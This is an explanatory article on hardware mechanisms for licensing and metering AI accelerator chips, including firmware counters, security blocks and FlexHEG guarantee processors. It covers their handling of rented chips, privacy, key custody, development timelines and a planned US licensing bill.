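A firmware update cannot remove the blocks, and a new tenant inherits whatever allowance remains. But each loss of power means that every block needs a new licence. This is especially awkward for a variant that Petrie proposes as insurance against broken cryptography. In this variant, a block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take:

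2²⁵ seconds ≈ 388 days

Petrie expects 100 licences to last five years if the chip rarely restarts. If the operator cut the power once a day at a handover, they would last just over three months.

The blocks do not need attestation to stop an unlicensed chip, but the authority would need it to know which chip it was licensing. In the main design, a block holds no secret key, so an attacker has nothing to extract, but the block also cannot sign its nonce. An operator with 1,000 registered chips and 100 smuggled ones could therefore submit nonces from the smuggled chips and explain them as restarts of registered chips. To prevent this, each chip would have to sign its blocks' nonces with its own identity key and include a count of restarts that nobody could lower.

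### A guarantee processor around the chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which seals the accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

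The guarantee processor is programmable, so a licence could be much more specific than a number of clock cycles. It could limit the number of arithmetic operations in one training run, or apply only to jobs above a certain size. To enforce a simple allowance, the processor would check the licence's signature, count the work, and stop passing instructions to the accelerator once the allowance ran out.

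*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes protected storage and accurate timekeeping among the requirements. Protected storage could let the guarantee processor keep its count through a reset, so a new tenant would start from the balance the last one left. A reliable clock could let it reject an expired licence.

New rules would take effect only if enough authorised parties signed them, for example any three of five governments. The guarantee processor might also require an update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. This would stop operators from staying on outdated rules, but the signatories could use it to impose harsher ones. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that an owner who rejected an update could always return to a basic rule, such as a limit on the number of connected chips.

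| | Adapted counters | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applies to | One chip | One block's nonce | A chip or a type of job |
| After a power cut | Allowance lost | Allowance lost | Count could survive in protected storage |
| After a firmware update | Check survives if rollback protection works | Blocks unaffected | New rules need several signatures |
| Attestation must report | Current and minimum firmware versions, last licence used | Chip identity, nonces, number of restarts | Current rules, remaining allowance, state of the enclosure, identity of the accelerator inside |

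Operators might be able to add a weaker version to chips they already own. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. The card could monitor data sent between servers, but NVLink traffic inside a server would bypass it. It could also read the GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocks this. Unless Nvidia changed the mode, the operator would have to choose between confidential computing for tenants and memory checks for the regulator.

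### Two tenants and one allowance

In a hypothetical case, an operator divides a chip equally between two tenants, A and B. The chip's weekly licence allows 1,000 units of arithmetic, and each tenant has paid for 500. Each half of the chip can do 100 units a day.

Tenant A works at full speed from Monday. Tenant B uses 50 units a day from Monday to Thursday and plans to use 100 a day from Friday to Sunday, which would bring its total to exactly 500.

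| End of day | Used by A | Used by B | Left on the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Friday | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Saturday | 600 | 400 | 0 |

When the chip stops on Saturday night, tenant B loses a fifth of what it paid for because tenant A exceeded its share. For the regulator, the control has worked, because the chip stopped at 1,000 units of work. But the regulator's reading would show only that total, not that tenant A had used 600 units of it.

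The firmware could keep a separate count for each tenant, but it would need a reliable way to tell their instances apart. The operator could also limit tenant A in its scheduling software. That seems sufficient if the regulator only wants to cap the total, because sharing the allowance fairly is then up to the operator and its customers.

A meter that counted clock cycles would avoid this dispute because it would run down at the same rate however hard tenant A worked. However, a tenant who left its half idle would get nothing for the cycles that passed. Each security block counts only the operations it controls, so the blocks in A's half would run out first while those in B's half kept working. Blocks in shared hardware could still run out early for both tenants. If the tenants took turns on the same processors, B would have no protection from A's use.

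### Certificates for individual jobs

To learn what a particular tenant did, the regulator needs evidence about the job. A hardware-backed workload certificate is a signed statement that a job met certain conditions, such as staying below a limit on training.

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have worked on the records behind such certificates. In EQTY's method, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loads, along with a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data the job loads later, so the record covers more than an ordinary launch measurement. An auditor could inspect the full record, or an approved program could check it and issue a certificate that revealed only whether the job passed. Each tenant could obtain a certificate without exposing its neighbour's work.

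A guarantee processor could also issue certificates. It might repeat a small part of the calculation to test whether the accelerator was reporting its work correctly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that repeating the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

A tenant who disguises a job is a harder problem. Even with trustworthy system software, a verifier needs a way to identify the code and find the model and data in memory when the tenant is trying to hide them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research challenge.

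A tenant could also hide a job by not requesting a certificate for it. A chip-wide meter would help reveal such omissions. If a chip had used 1,000 units and its certificates accounted for only 700, the regulator would know to ask about the other 300.

### Clusters with older chips

A developer could connect chips that have a control to older chips that lack it. In the FlexHEG proposals, compliant chips would guard against this by checking one another before joining a cluster. Each guarantee processor could request the others' attestation reports and share encryption keys only with those that enforced the approved rules. An older chip could not produce a valid report, so it could not decrypt any data it received from the cluster.

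Suppose a rule limits clusters to 512 chips, and an operator connects 512 compliant chips to 128 older ones. Without mutual checks, the compliant chips might count only themselves and allow the job. Mutual checks would make them refuse to exchange usable training data with the older chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could use the same encryption to release a finished model's weights only in a form that other approved chips can decrypt. This would prevent an operator from training a model under the rules and then running it on older chips that don't enforce them. But the model's answers to users must still be readable, and the operator could use them to train another model on the older chips.

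Mutual checks also do not stop the 128 older chips from working as their own cluster. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without controls keeps growing while developers work on new mechanisms, so they favour methods that operators can add to existing hardware. Until operators add such methods, a regulator would have to track the older chips by other means, such as an inventory and inspections.

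### Privacy, single points of failure and speed

A guarantee processor that reads everything entering and leaving a chip can see both tenants' data. Petrie and colleagues reply that the design would be open source, would send nothing out without the owner's permission, and could work in a data centre with no outside connection. These are good protections for a company that owns its chips, but the owner of a rented chip is the operator, whom the tenants may distrust. Tenants would therefore need their own attestation report to confirm that the current rules do not let the operator read their data.

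Even a simple meter can leak information. In the example above, tenant A could subtract its own 600 units from the chip's total to find tenant B's usage, so only the regulator should be able to read the total.

Security blocks raise a different privacy concern, because random nonces could conceal stolen data. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes per round of licences, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. One of Petrie's variants builds each nonce from a block number and a counter. An operator could predict these nonces, so they would leave much less room for hidden data.

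Ansari objects mainly that the guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats it can bypass every rule it enforces, and a fault in it could stop every tenant's work on the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. This would protect against one faulty processor, though they caution that it may also give a compromised one more opportunity for sabotage.

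The enclosure is also a weak point. In 2025, four commercial devices had the highest US government rating for physical security, and nobody had publicly broken them. But they protect cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, would also make repairs harder.

According to Ansari, nobody has published a good estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow down an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. They note that modern network cards can already encrypt 800 gigabits a second. But encryption slows large NVLink transfers on Blackwell by more than a tenth, so the 1–2% target looks optimistic for a processor that handles all of a chip's traffic. Adapted counters and security blocks should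 add less overhead because most data would not pass through an extra processor.

### Who holds the keys

In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator signs the licences and the chip maker signs the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so anyone with the maker's signing key could replace the regulator's key or remove the licence check. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the maker's key or persuade an employee to put a backdoor into an official release. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a second signature on firmware, but existing chips might not be able to check one.

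Security blocks avoid this dependence because the regulator's public key is part of the circuit. Neither the maker nor the regulator can change it after manufacture. Anyone who stole the matching private key could issue unlimited licences for every chip with that circuit. If the regulator lost the private key, those chips would stop working permanently.

Petrie proposes splitting signing authority among several parties, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences that last several days would also give operators time to fix a broken network connection. These precautions seem essential for cloud companies, since a failure at the licensing authority could otherwise cut off thousands of unrelated customers.

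Petrie thinks chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they could get bad publicity for refusing a customer. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. A foreign buyer might object to an American regulator, since whoever controls the licences can stop a chip by not renewing them. Baker and colleagues recommend that any mechanism with this power require several parties to approve its use. The buyer would more easily accept a group of signatories that included its own government, though such a group might take longer to act against a real violation.

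Shared control of licences would not remove every dependence on the chip maker, which would probably still certify each chip's identity key.

### What Caliptra and OpenTitan make visible

Two open-source projects offer an alternative to the closed security firmware in chips like the H100. OpenTitan is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is a block that companies can build into their own processors. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposals recommend designs like these for the guarantee processor.

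Both projects publish their circuit descriptions and firmware, so a reviewer can see how the design measures the next piece of firmware. The reviewer can also look for commands that would expose a secret key and for errors the designers missed. This openness would be a large improvement on the H100.

A published design does not show what the factory made. The chip maker decides how to connect the Caliptra block to the rest of the chip, and it supplies parts that depend on the manufacturing process, such as fuses and memory. Outsiders cannot see whether the maker kept a copy of a secret key. The design of the rest of the GPU may still be unpublished. The block could correctly report that the approved meter was running while a hidden circuit elsewhere let some of the work bypass the meter.

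Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits. If every chip had the same backdoor, inspectors might need only one. If the maker had altered just 0.1% of them, inspectors would need about 3,000 for a good chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Recognising an alteration would then mean comparing the scanned chip with its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as another open problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the guarantee processor's logic on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure might be easier to inspect, and its users could change the configuration without changing the logic, which would make it hard for a manufacturer to plan a backdoor in advance.

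### Prototypes and development times

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a FlexHEG prototype made from ordinary components for less than $5,000, most of which went on the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, another prototype had taken detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Petrie's paper on security blocks presents a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but no test chip.

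These demonstrations are useful, but they are far from a sealed product that could resist a government. Published estimates suggest how long the remaining work might take.

| Design | Date of estimate | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check in firmware | April 2024 | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 months for a sturdier version, about a year to deployment at best |
| On-chip mechanisms in general | 2024 | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to become widespread |
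| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | April 2025 | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development |

The FlexHEG estimate, counted from when chip makers begin serious work, is one to four years to change the chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones. If they began in December 2026, this would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that date now seems realistic only for simpler firmware or add-on versions.

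### Foster's planned licensing bill

In November 2026, Representative Foster said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, which, as the Argentine news site Infobae points out, would help the government locate diverted chips but not disable them.

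Foster had already described a licence check at start-up to Reuters in 2025. Checking at start-up or connection would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would not by itself enforce a licence continuously, because a server that stayed on for six months might need only one check. If Foster wants the government to be able to withdraw permission before the next check, the bill should require licences that expire after a set time or a set amount of work.

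The bill would also need to settle how licences apply to rented chips. If a licence depends only on the chip and its owner, the operator can keep the same licence when tenants change. If the licence also depends on the customer, the operator will need a new one for some rentals, and the government will have to check the customer's identity separately.

Foster's choice of security standard will largely determine the timetable. Congress could give chip makers about a year for a firmware licence check if it accepted the risk of physical attacks. A requirement for new tamper-resistant hardware would need a much later deadline, and probably a separate rule for the millions of chips already in use.
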